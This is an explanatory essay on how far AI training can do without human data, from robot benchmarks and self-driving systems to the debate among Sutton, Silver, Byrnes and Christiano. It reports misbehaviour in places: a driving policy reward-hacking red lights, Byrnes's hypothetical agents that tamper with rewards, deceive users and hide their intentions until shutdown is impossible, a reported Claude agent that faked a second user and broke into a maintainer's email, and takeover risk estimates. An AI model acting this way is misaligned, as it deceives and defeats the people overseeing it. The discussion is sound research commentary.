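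The real-robot scores in the table come from eight to 11 tasks per system. The test that deliberately changed the rooms was simulated, and its best score was lower than any of the others. The 13-hour espresso run and the laundry session in a new home used real robots, but with a policy trained with far more human teaching. No result here combines a real robot, unfamiliar homes, hours of work and no demonstrations.

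That could change quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) follows five robot benchmarks. The share of their tasks that the best policy could do reliably (in at least four attempts out of five) rose from 17% to 25% in the year before August 2026, then to 43% by November. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's index, although they are slow and expensive, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Playground projects that if the recent pace held for another year, the best policy would complete 90% of the most difficult tasks on one of the main tests with real robots, at about $12 each. Three months is a short period from which to project a year, and a person could still do a task such as loading a dishwasher for less than $12.

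## Self-driving cars: from human driving to simulated experience

A robot arm needs an operator for every demonstration, but a car with cameras can record one whenever somebody drives it. Developers have trained cars to copy human drivers in this way for more than thirty years. Recordings of routine driving are now plentiful, but recordings of dangerous situations are scarce because competent drivers rarely get into them. In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained driving policies with no human driving to copy, and the ways those policies fail help show what the demonstrations contributed.

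### Copying human drivers

ALVINN, one of the earliest neural networks to steer a road vehicle, took in images from a camera and a laser range finder and produced a direction to travel. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) trained the first version on simulated pictures of roads rather than on a person's driving, and it could then follow real roads under certain conditions. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned to drive a modified Chevrolet van from less than five minutes of a person's driving. That driving lacked examples of getting back on course, so Pomerleau shifted the camera images in software to make the van appear off course and paired each one with the steering that would correct it.

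Nearly thirty years later, Waymo had far more data, but Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that even 30 million examples were not enough for plain behavioural cloning to handle complex situations. Their network had an easier job than ALVINN's, since other software identified the surrounding objects and carried out the steering. They disturbed the recorded driving to create bad situations, then added terms to the loss that penalised undesirable events and encouraged progress. The improved network drove a real car. It had learned partly from the recordings and partly from these penalties, which people had to write.

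Other companies have relied more on large amounts of driving data. Tesla collects video from its customers' cars, and the British company Wayve trains large models on driving from several countries. Such models can work in a new city that resembles those in their training data, but Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, note that Wayve still needs local demonstrations where traffic is very different. Collecting them is expensive. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer*, estimate that a commercial system uses hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings, all from cars that people have to operate and whose sensors they have to calibrate.

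### Adding a reward for not crashing

The log loss of behavioural cloning gives a second of cruising the same weight as a second before a collision. Reinforcement learning can correct this by scoring the outcome. In outline, a combined method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r(s,a) \,\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{human data}}\big[ \log \pi(a \mid s) \big]$$

where the first term is the reward for the policy's own driving in simulation, the second is imitation of recorded drivers, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

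*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) describes a test of imitation combined with reinforcement learning, using simple rewards, on more than 100,000 miles of city driving. The researchers sorted the test scenarios by how likely they were to end in a collision. Imitation alone did well on the easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly. On the hardest, adding reinforcement learning cut failures by more than 38%. That is a large gain, but up to 62% of the failures remained.

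### Waymo's training loop

Waymo has since built its training around practice in simulation. It adapts one large model into three: a Driver that chooses the car's path, a Simulator that generates traffic and sensor readings, and a Critic that grades the driving. All three are too large for everyday use, so Waymo trains smaller models to reproduce what they do.

In what Waymo calls the inner loop, the Driver practises in the Simulator and receives rewards and penalties. An outer loop uses trips on real roads:

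1. The Critic flags poor driving in the records of fully autonomous trips.
2. Waymo generates better behaviour for those moments, and the Driver trains on it.
3. The new Driver repeats the situations in the Simulator, and the Critic checks that the fault has gone.
4. Waymo releases the new version only if its safety framework finds no unreasonable risk.

Waymo used to depend heavily on recordings of people driving, but its cars have now driven far more miles autonomously than those recordings cover. Most of the raw experience, and many of the mistakes the system learns from, therefore come from its own driving.

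The Simulator can also produce events that no Waymo car has encountered. Published examples include elephants and tornadoes. It uses a model that Waymo built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's generator of interactive 3D worlds, which had already learned from a huge collection of videos. Engineers can type a request for snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, rearrange the other road users, or replay a real trip to see what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding.

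People in this loop mostly set criteria and check results. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the company has tuned the Critic to catch everything from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking. Software labels much of the data, though such software has usually learned from human labels. Engineers investigate the most complex cases, riders and local residents send complaints and suggestions, and experts weigh the evidence before each release.

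Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the Driver would risk "grading its own homework". But the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all come from the same underlying model, so they may share a blind spot. As a partial safeguard, a separate program in the car checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo's accident record is a more independent test. After more than 100 million miles without a human driver, Waymo reported less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers would have had.

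### Safety drivers and remote assistants

Human help in training is separate from human help on the road. A *safety driver* sits behind the wheel during tests and takes over when something goes wrong. A *remote assistant* works from an office and advises a car that has stopped or is unsure, for example by confirming that a lane is closed, while the car usually keeps steering itself. The amount of help a car needs on the road does not show how much human driving it learned from. A car that needs no help may have learned from thousands of hours of it.

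The two kinds of help overlap, because a safety driver's correction can become a demonstration, much as in DAgger. But when a driver brakes early, no one finds out whether the car would have braked by itself. This is one of the reasons Waymo gives for saying that supervised miles cannot replace driverless ones.

Public figures on how often robotaxis need help are scarce, and Waymo's two accounts of its training include none. In 2023 Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, said that remote staff were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time. Cruise has since closed its robotaxi service, so the figure is a poor guide to today's cars. Any such rate also depends on where a company lets its cars drive. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo had put driverless cars in 15 US cities by August, and they kept encountering situations they weren't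 prepared for. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways nationwide in November, after California regulators had banned them from the state's freeways. Such a withdrawal could reduce how often the cars need help even if the software hasn't improved.

### GIGAFLOW: practice without human driving

In 2025, Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driving policy called GIGAFLOW without human driving data. It learned by self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did, with the same policy driving every car in the simulation.

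The simulation was fast because it contained no pictures, and each car instead received a list of numbers describing the shape of the road and the positions and speeds of nearby objects. Xiong and colleagues report a total of 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, about five times as far as Waymo's cars had driven on real roads without a driver by August 2026. In a long test among copies of itself, the finished policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents.

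Without demonstrations, the reward had to specify how to drive. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out that a car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may get there sideways, in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. GIGAFLOW's designers prevented this with nine reward terms that they tuned individually.

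Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a similar set when they tried to build on GIGAFLOW. A car earned 0.25 for each waypoint on its route and smaller amounts for keeping to its lane, facing the right way and continuing to move. It lost points for leaving the road, running a red light or accelerating too sharply. Hitting another vehicle at $v$ metres per second cost

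$$C\,(1 + 0.1\,v)$$

where the program drew $C$ at random between 0 and 1 for each car. At 10 metres a second, a car with $C = 1$ lost 2 points in a collision, as much as it would earn from eight waypoints. A car with $C = 0.05$ lost 0.1, less than a single waypoint was worth. The policy received these weights as part of its input, so one network learned to drive both cautiously and recklessly, and had to cope with both kinds of driver around it. For the final tests, the researchers set the weights to their maximum.

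Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, object that GIGAFLOW's maps were all variants of a few artificial towns and that its simulation left out construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians. They add these to their simulator by hand, along with scripted drivers, crashed cars and several kinds of traffic-light controller. Their policies learn without demonstrations, but the simulated world they learn from contains a great deal of human knowledge about roads.

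### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues took the opposite approach, making the reward as simple as possible and using a small amount of human driving to teach driving etiquette. A car received 1 for coming within two metres of its destination, −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

The human driving came from a public Waymo dataset of nine-second recordings, in which an expert driver had control of the recording car. Two hundred of them make up 30 minutes. The researchers first trained a policy $\tau$, called the *anchor*, to copy these drivers. They then froze it and trained a new policy $\pi_\theta$ from scratch by self-play, minimising

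$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the usual PPO loss for earning reward. The second is a KL penalty with $\lambda = 0.075$. The two policies appear in the opposite order from the one used in RLHF's penalty, so the penalty is largest when the new policy almost never does something that the anchor does often.

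Suppose that in some situation the anchor policy gives way 80% of the time and goes ahead 20% of the time. If the new policy gives way half the time, the KL divergence is 0.19. If it gives way only 1% of the time, the divergence is 3.19, nearly 17 times as large. The penalty is therefore small when a policy does something somewhat less often than human drivers, but large when it almost never does something they usually do.

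The average is over situations that the new policy reaches on its own, including many that are not in the recordings. The anchor plays a similar role to the expert in DAgger, but it may be a poor guide in situations very different from those in its 30 minutes of data.

Training used 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second each, about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. For the main test, the policy controlled one car in each of 10,000 new scenes while every other road user repeated its recorded movements. Because a recorded car can run into the back of a car that has slowed down, the researchers separately counted the collisions that the policy caused. They compared the policy with SMART, a leading imitation model that was further trained on its own simulated driving.

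| Method | Human driving | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Arrived safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
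| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Anchoring self-play to thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half the rate of a model trained on 52 days of human driving. Using sixty times as much data brought no clear further reduction. Earlier, *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had kept self-play close to a large model of human driving that, according to Cornelisse and colleagues, was trained on the whole Waymo dataset.

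However, the share of cars that arrived safely hardly changed. With 30 minutes of data, the policy hit other road users less often but left the road more often, and the two changes cancelled out. The human examples may be part of the reason. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the real drivers' paths in the simulator, about 1% of them counted as leaving the road.

The crashes also became milder. Self-play alone produced 213 at-fault collisions. In 23.3% of them, or about 50, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, above which serious injury becomes much more likely. An anchored policy had 62 at-fault collisions, of which 2%, or about one, were that severe. Speed probably explains much of the difference. Self-play alone finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, because its algorithm gives early rewards more weight than late ones. The anchored policy took 6.4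 seconds, left larger gaps and gave way at junctions.

The 30-minute anchor drove badly on its own, arriving safely in only 37% of scenes. The policy must therefore have learned to drive mainly from practice, and learned from the anchor which of many workable driving styles people use. SMART resembled human drivers more closely than any of the self-play policies did, but it crashed more often than the anchored policies that used at least 30 minutes of data.

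The experiment does not show that 30 minutes of human driving is better than GIGAFLOW's nine tuned reward terms, because its version of self-play without human data had only the simple reward. Replayed drivers also cannot react, so they are an imperfect stand-in for people. Policies that practised directly against the recordings caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of tests with recorded traffic, but did worse than the anchored policies when they drove among copies of themselves. The anchored policies' at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% in the 200 hardest scenes.

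The "no human data" condition still used some human driving data. Its maps, starting positions and destinations came from real recordings, so even the policy trained by self-play alone practised trips that people had taken. That policy also knew the exact position of nearby road users. Nobody tested any of these policies on a road.

### Giving a self-taught driver cameras

A real car has to use its sensors to work out where everything is. Rendering realistic images for billions of practice steps would be very slow, so Xiong and colleagues separated learning to drive from learning to see. They used Wu and colleagues' simulator to train a policy by self-play on lists of positions for 96 hours, over 2.4 billion simulated kilometres. They then froze the policy and used it as a teacher.

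The student received 1.83 million real camera images, and the teacher received the same scenes described as lists of objects. Training brought the student's action probabilities close to the teacher's. Neither of them copied the human driver's actions at any stage. In photorealistic reconstructions of real streets, the student matched or beat earlier camera-based systems, which had mostly learned by imitation. People still had to drive the cars that took the images, and each image needed an accurate description of the scene, but the data can come from good or bad drivers.

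A team at the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi used a similar method for *DriveZero* (2026). Its teacher practised in almost 200,000 simulated worlds at once, built from real driving logs, mostly alongside recorded or rule-based traffic instead of copies of itself. People designed its reward, which multiplied six scores between 0 and 1 for qualities such as safety and comfort, so a low score for one quality reduced the reward however high the others were. The student then learned from cameras alone.

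One of the team's experiments tested whether a student learned better by copying the teacher or human drivers. On a test called NAVSIM, a student that copied the recorded human drivers scored 93.9, and one that copied the teacher on the same routes scored 93.6. The score rose to 94.4 when the teacher also demonstrated routes that the human hadn't taken. Unlike a recording, the artificial teacher could show what would have happened if the car had, for example, turned left instead. The differences are small, and the method still relied on some human driving, because the teacher's practice destinations were points that the human driver had gone on to reach.

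The best version of DriveZero scored 95.3 on the same test, against 94.8 for the human drivers. Its lead came from making more progress (92.5 against 87.5). The human drivers had perfect scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable surface, while DriveZero scored 99.2 and 99.4. In the team's examples, DriveZero continues along an apparently clear road where people hesitate. Some of those people were probably just slow, but others may have noticed something that the scoring program did not account for. In a harder test, where the simulated car's actions affect what happens next, DriveZero completed just over half of the route on average, which was still the best result in the comparison.

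*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes Gigapixel, a system in which a student model drives from simple rendered images in traffic made up of other learning cars. As in DAgger, an expert labels the situations the student gets into, but here the expert is a self-taught teacher model.

Xiaomi has also used the teacher policy, but not the camera-only student, to drive a small fleet of cars on a crowded city street. For this, the company retrained the policy on its own logs and added self-play, because recorded and rule-based traffic does not respond the way real drivers do. It published a video but no figures for distance, errors or human interventions.

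### What other drivers expect

Sisask and colleagues hope to deploy a self-taught driving policy on the streets of Tartu, Estonia, so they trained one on a map of the city. They then checked which traffic rules it had learned.

The policy had learned to run some red lights without losing points. The simulator represented a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and the car lost points for crossing the line. The policy sometimes avoided this penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the line. This reward hacking accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined. Most of the rest came from a difference in how the training simulator and the test defined a violation.

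Stop lines had almost no effect on which car went first. The reward did not account for them, and the researchers did not want cars to stop unless another vehicle had priority. They staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one emerging from a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the lines from the policy changed the outcome of one encounter.

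This works well when every car runs the same policy, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait and might not slow down. Sisask and colleagues concluded that their policies relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. In another test, the policy pulled out to overtake and met a scripted car coming the other way. Both cars braked in time but then stayed stopped. The policy was also inconsistent with pedestrians, stopping for 39% of those waiting at a crossing.

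These failures may not all be inherent in self-play. GIGAFLOW, which was about ten times the size of the Tartu models, rarely ran red lights in the same tests, although its designers seem to have modelled the lights in much the same way. Sisask and colleagues cannot explain the difference. They could close the red-light loophole with a better penalty, but they have not found a general way to check in code whether a car has given way. For behaviour of that kind, they suggest adding human data, as Cornelisse and colleagues did.

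The stop line is a convention, like the choice of door in a cooperative game. Traffic flows because everyone expects the side road to give way, but it would also flow if everyone expected the main road to. Physics does not determine which road gives way, so a car cannot learn the convention from a simulator that contains only roads, cars and a penalty for crashing. It can learn it only from people, through their driving, a reward they wrote or a rule they recorded.

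Maps contain more of these conventions than one might expect. Wang and colleagues moved a policy learned from human drivers in Boston to Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left, and it reached its destination 42% of the time. They then trained it by self-play on Singapore's map, with a KL penalty for diverging from the Boston policy. This training used the local speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of local drivers, and it raised the success rate above 90%. Wu and colleagues' policies also learned to drive on the left without instruction, because the map includes the direction of each lane.

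Other conventions depend entirely on what people are doing at the moment. A police officer directing traffic overrides the lights, the markings and the map. Waymo gives an officer's hand signals as an example of what its cars' language and vision model is meant to interpret. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis to update their software because they had trouble with manually controlled intersections and closed freeway lanes. Hogan reports that one of the incidents behind California's freeway ban involved a Waymo car that tried to drive past a moving police roadblock.

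## Is human supervision a temporary phase?

Training AI systems for some tasks now takes far less human input than it used to, and researchers disagree about how far this decline will go. Some expect systems to learn almost entirely from their own experience. Others expect people to keep contributing in new ways, such as by building tests and simulated workplaces. Still others think systems may learn skills, but not suitable goals, without people.

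### The case for experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, made the historical argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on 70 years of AI research. He found that researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first. Progress then leveled off, and a more general method overtook those programs by using far more computing. Chess researchers had spent years encoding human understanding of the game when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

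In Sutton's view, the main cause is that computing keeps getting cheaper. In July 2026 he told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, that computing power had doubled every 18 months for decades. At that rate, a fixed budget buys about 100 times as much computing power after ten years. A typical research project ends too soon to benefit from much of this growth, so adding human knowledge looks like the better use of the researchers' time.

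The essay opposes knowledge that researchers build in by hand, which is different from data that people produce. It praises modern speech recognition for "learning on huge training sets". A language model has few built-in rules about grammar or the world and learns from trillions of tokens, so it fits much of the lesson. The argument against relying on human data came later.

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman at most of them. They say the best human data will soon run out, and that human data can't contain theorems or technologies nobody has discovered yet. Human data also contains people's mistakes. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years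 ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these views by testing their ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems must do the same.

The main example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

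Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from long *streams* of experience instead of short, separate conversations. A health assistant, for instance, might follow someone's sleep, exercise and diet for months and learn which advice worked. Its rewards would be *grounded*, meaning they would come from the measured effects of its actions. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty provides a grounded reward. An expert who only reads the recipe and rates it is guessing at the result, and a system trained on such guesses cannot discover a good recipe that the expert underrates.

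People can still provide feedback in the era of experience. Silver and Sutton note that experience and human data are not exact opposites. A dog, for example, learns entirely from experience, but its owner is part of that experience.

### How users would steer the reward

An agent that pursued a single measurement, such as the number of steps someone takes in a day, would not be a general assistant. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that combines many measurements and adapts to what the user wants. They describe the idea in words, but it can be written as two linked problems. If $\phi$ stands for the adjustable settings of the reward function $r_\phi$, and $U$ measures how satisfied the user is, then

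$$\pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad \max_{\phi}\; U(\pi_\phi)$$

The agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward under the current settings, and the user's feedback changes the settings.

Suppose someone asks the health assistant to improve their fitness, and the reward adds points for steps and sleep and subtracts them for a high resting heart rate. The assistant finds that late-night walks raise the step count. The user complains of being tired, so the reward is changed to give sleep more weight, and the assistant stops suggesting the walks. That one complaint has changed how the system scores thousands of later decisions. RLHF also learns its reward from people, but its reward model usually scores an answer before anyone has acted on it.

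Silver and Sutton acknowledge that long-running, autonomous agents would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents which no longer think in human terms may be harder to understand. They also see some safety benefits. An agent that noticed people's distress could change its behaviour, and developers could correct a bad reward gradually. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which may limit how fast AI can improve itself. They do not claim that any of this guarantees good behaviour.

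### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both men now run companies based on these ideas. Silver left Google DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). It aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, and several of its senior staff worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which mastered the video game *StarCraft II*. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes the company as an "anti-LLM" developer that wants to build "superlearners". The money will pay for a serious test of the idea, but it is not evidence that it works.

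Sutton's company, Oak Lab, is at an earlier stage. He founded it in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed, after both left Keen Technologies, the games programmer John Carmack's AI company. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026), Oak Lab's algorithms learn from events as they happen, without storing or replaying data. The long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that can learn and plan on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Sutton considers current deep learning too weak for this. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes him as saying that it needs "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking".

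Sutton and Javed also reject synthetic data, which they call "a big mistake" in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need constant updating. The 2025 essay similarly argues that a strong agent would soon outgrow any fixed method of generating data. If they are right, model-written demonstrations and practice in simulators are temporary substitutes too. AlphaGo Zero would be an exception, because the rules of Go describe its entire world.

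For robots, this means learning on hardware. Sutton told Yicai about a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing, a joint project between a Chinese company and his non-profit institute, Openmind. It aims to build robots sturdy enough to survive months of trial and error, which would break ordinary robots.

In a speech reported by ScienceNet, a Chinese science news site, Sutton presented OaK (Options and Knowledge), a design for an agent that sets its own subproblems and learns skills by solving them. He said that nobody could build it yet and that general AI might be five, ten or twenty years away. He told Yicai that the industry's focus on human data over the past eight years had disappointed him. But he expects learning from experience to be as widely accepted in another eight years as language models are now.

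One of Rich Sutton's criticisms of language models already looks too strong. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* reports that in June 2026 he called generative AI good at imitation but incapable of real discovery, because it can't evaluate its own output. Five months later, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Sutton could reply that a proof checker evaluated the work, which would support his case for feedback from outside the model. But a system built on human text still helped find a proof that no human text contained.

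### Human input in a new form

The data company Scale AI replied to Silver and Sutton soon after their essay appeared. Scale accepts that agents will learn from interacting with the world, but it expects "a paradigm shift in the form factor of human data" rather than the end of human data. It expects human-made datasets to remain the foundation and people to build the environments in which agents practise.

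Scale argues that the world doesn't supply convenient rewards, because signs of success can be rare, late or ambiguous, especially in professional work. A lawyer may wait years to find out whether a contract was well drafted, and may never find out if nobody disputes it. An agent can practise drafting contracts only if someone invents the clients, writes the documents and decides how to score the result. Scale also wants to measure models against leading human experts before trying to surpass them, which is one reason it helped create *Humanity's Last Exam*, a difficult test.

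Scale sells human data, evaluations and environments, so it benefits if developers believe this. But other companies are investing on the basis of the same prediction. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the start-up Plato raised the money to build simulated jobs for AI agents, and that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, was among its backers. Laboratories' rising spending on rubrics and environments is also consistent with the prediction.

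Lambert's account of language models offers a more independent argument. People still write many of the prompts, and their feedback captures preferences that nobody has managed to put into words. No instrument can measure whether a reply to a frightened person was kind, for example, and better models do not make such preferences any easier to measure.

The prediction is vague about how much human input will remain. Models can already write many rubrics and tests, and Cléo builds simulated environments for robots. Human input would still "persist" if it shrank to one typed sentence, such as "improve my fitness", but that would not employ tens of thousands of contractors. Silver and Sutton could accept such a future too, since they expect a small amount of human data to guide a lot of autonomous learning.

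Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, makes a more practical case for human data. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, an essay he wrote in 2025 after hearing an interview with Sutton, he points out that animals do not start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has already given it much of that ability. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate text from the internet. Karpathy calls this training "our crappy evolution", and reinforcement learning can then improve the resulting model.

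Karpathy had tried the alternative in the 2010s, on an OpenAI project that trained agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He later said the project had come far too early, because agents that click and type at random almost never earn a reward. Today's computer-using agents start with a language model that has already learned what a button labelled "Submit" does. On this view, imitation is necessary for now because it makes the first successes likely enough to learn from, but a better starting point could one day replace it.

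### Skill without goals

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful AI systems will be reinforcement learning agents and not language models, but he strongly disagrees with them about whether such systems will be safe. In early 2026 he told the podcast host Liron Shapira that this branch of AI was a "forgotten backwater" and that he both expected and feared its growth. He objects to the idea that users could steer such agents with an adjustable reward.

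Byrnes starts with the fitness example. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on the result of a Spanish exam, the agent could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's reported satisfaction to the reward doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could pressure or deceive the user into reporting it. He then considers the settings that the user's feedback would adjust. If every available combination of measurements rewards some dangerous behaviour, even a clever method for choosing among them will choose a dangerous one.

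Silver and Sutton propose correcting the reward when problems appear. Byrnes agrees that this works today. If a simulated boat spins in circles to collect points, its designers switch it off and change the reward. But he argues that a sufficiently capable planner would treat being switched off as an obstacle and prepare for it, perhaps by behaving well until its designers could no longer stop it, and by then it would be too late to correct the reward.

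Byrnes also thinks that human data affects how a system treats people, as well as teaching it skills. A pretrained language model tends to behave as people do in its training text, so he takes a chatbot's apparent kindness as some evidence that it is not merely pretending. An agent that learned only from rewards would not inherit this tendency. It might understand what people wanted without caring, as a hunter understands a deer. If Byrnes is right, removing human data could remove both a limit on what a system can do and a source of its decency.

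Much of this is reasoning about systems that do not exist, and the evidence from current ones is mixed. In a comment below the essay, Byrnes predicted that companies would soon correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model without new ideas. Some of the models Gray Swan tested in December 2026 rarely cheated, but others cheated in most runs. Ordinary correction has evidently worked for some developers, but Byrnes expected that, so it doesn't test his claim that such correction will fail for more capable agents.

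Paul Christiano is worried about the systems companies are building now. He led the 2017 experiments that taught a simulated robot to do backflips from human comparisons, and he recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he put the chance at about 50% if development continued as fast as possible.

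Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, described RLHF as a temporary fix. Training gives models an incentive to score highly, which is not the same as helping people, and models are learning to exploit the difference. Christiano gave an example from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The project's maintainer stood in its way, and the agent treated this human check as part of the problem to solve, inventing a second user to vouch for the code and breaking into the maintainer's email.

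According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current method has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

Human approval is still an imperfect training target. Human judges reward flattery, miss subtle errors and disagree about what they want, and training on their approval can teach a model to mislead them. Silver and Sutton object to expert ratings partly for the same reasons. A measured outcome may be a better guide than a judge's opinion, as long as the agent hasn't learned to tamper with the measurement.

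Byrnes hopes for a reward function rather than more feedback. The function would make an agent care about people for their own sake, as most people care about one another, but he says nobody yet knows how to write it. If someone did, people would supply the goal once, in the design, and might have little left to supply during training. So people can be essential as the source of a system's goals even if they are not good at judging its work.

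### What would change people's minds

The easiest of these disagreements to test is whether developers can do without pretraining on human text. The strongest support for Sutton's side would be an agent that started with random parameters and became useful outside games, for instance by learning to write working software, with no language model used in its training. It would support the other side if Ineffable and Oak Lab, after years of well-funded attempts, also began with pretrained language models, or succeeded only in worlds with exact rules. For now, the evidence favours pretraining. AlphaProof began with human proofs, and the models that Cowsik and colleagues trained on no natural data were tiny and predicted text poorly.

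Even a clear success might leave room for argument. An agent that teaches itself to read could learn from the web, and Silver and Sutton could count that as experience. Byrnes bases the distinction on how the system uses the text. In pretraining, seeing that people write a certain word makes the model more likely to write it. A reinforcement learning agent would learn only that people write it, and would then decide whether doing the same served its purpose.

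Testing whether rewards can do without human judgement would require a second measurement that the agent could not influence. Suppose a health assistant learned for a year from rewards supplied by wearable devices, and a clinic then examined its users. If the clinic's measurements of their health improved as much as the rewards, across many kinds of task and without designers repeatedly patching the reward, critics such as Byrnes would have less reason to think measured rewards inevitably go wrong. If the rewards kept rising while the clinic's measurements levelled off or fell, as happens with over-optimised reward models, Silver and Sutton would have to rely much more on people's corrections.

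In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects reward functions to miss what people mean, partly because they are "written in code, not in natural language". But a program can use a language model to judge whether an action was considerate, and AI feedback already works this way. Byrnes replies that adding a learned judge changes how an agent can game the reward but doesn't prevent it. The rubric experiments support him so far, since a stronger judge greatly reduced the false credits but did not stop the policy from exploiting gaps in the rubric. If a judge kept a much more capable policy from gaming the reward, that would be evidence against him.

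The studies of Hanabi, Diplomacy and driving suggest that systems that act among people need data about people beforehand, because self-play can settle on conventions that nobody else uses. A self-taught driving policy would challenge this if it entered an unfamiliar city and gave way as local drivers expected, without recordings of those drivers or hand-written rules about local customs. The result would be less impressive if the policy learned those customs through hundreds of near misses. Sutton could fairly call the near misses experience, but the policy would be learning from other drivers while endangering them. The case for keeping human examples would be stronger if larger self-play systems kept making the same mistakes until someone added such examples.

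The remaining disagreement is whether human oversight should end if training no longer needs it. Sutton questions why people assume that AI systems which don't exist yet will be terrible and refuse to cooperate. Byrnes replies that Sutton readily predicts what such systems will be able to do, so he should also be willing to reason about what they will want. Hinton compares people overseeing a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. This could be a reason not to build the system, or to have other machines supervise it. According to Patel, Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that using AI to help supervise AI is unlikely to work for the agents he has in mind.

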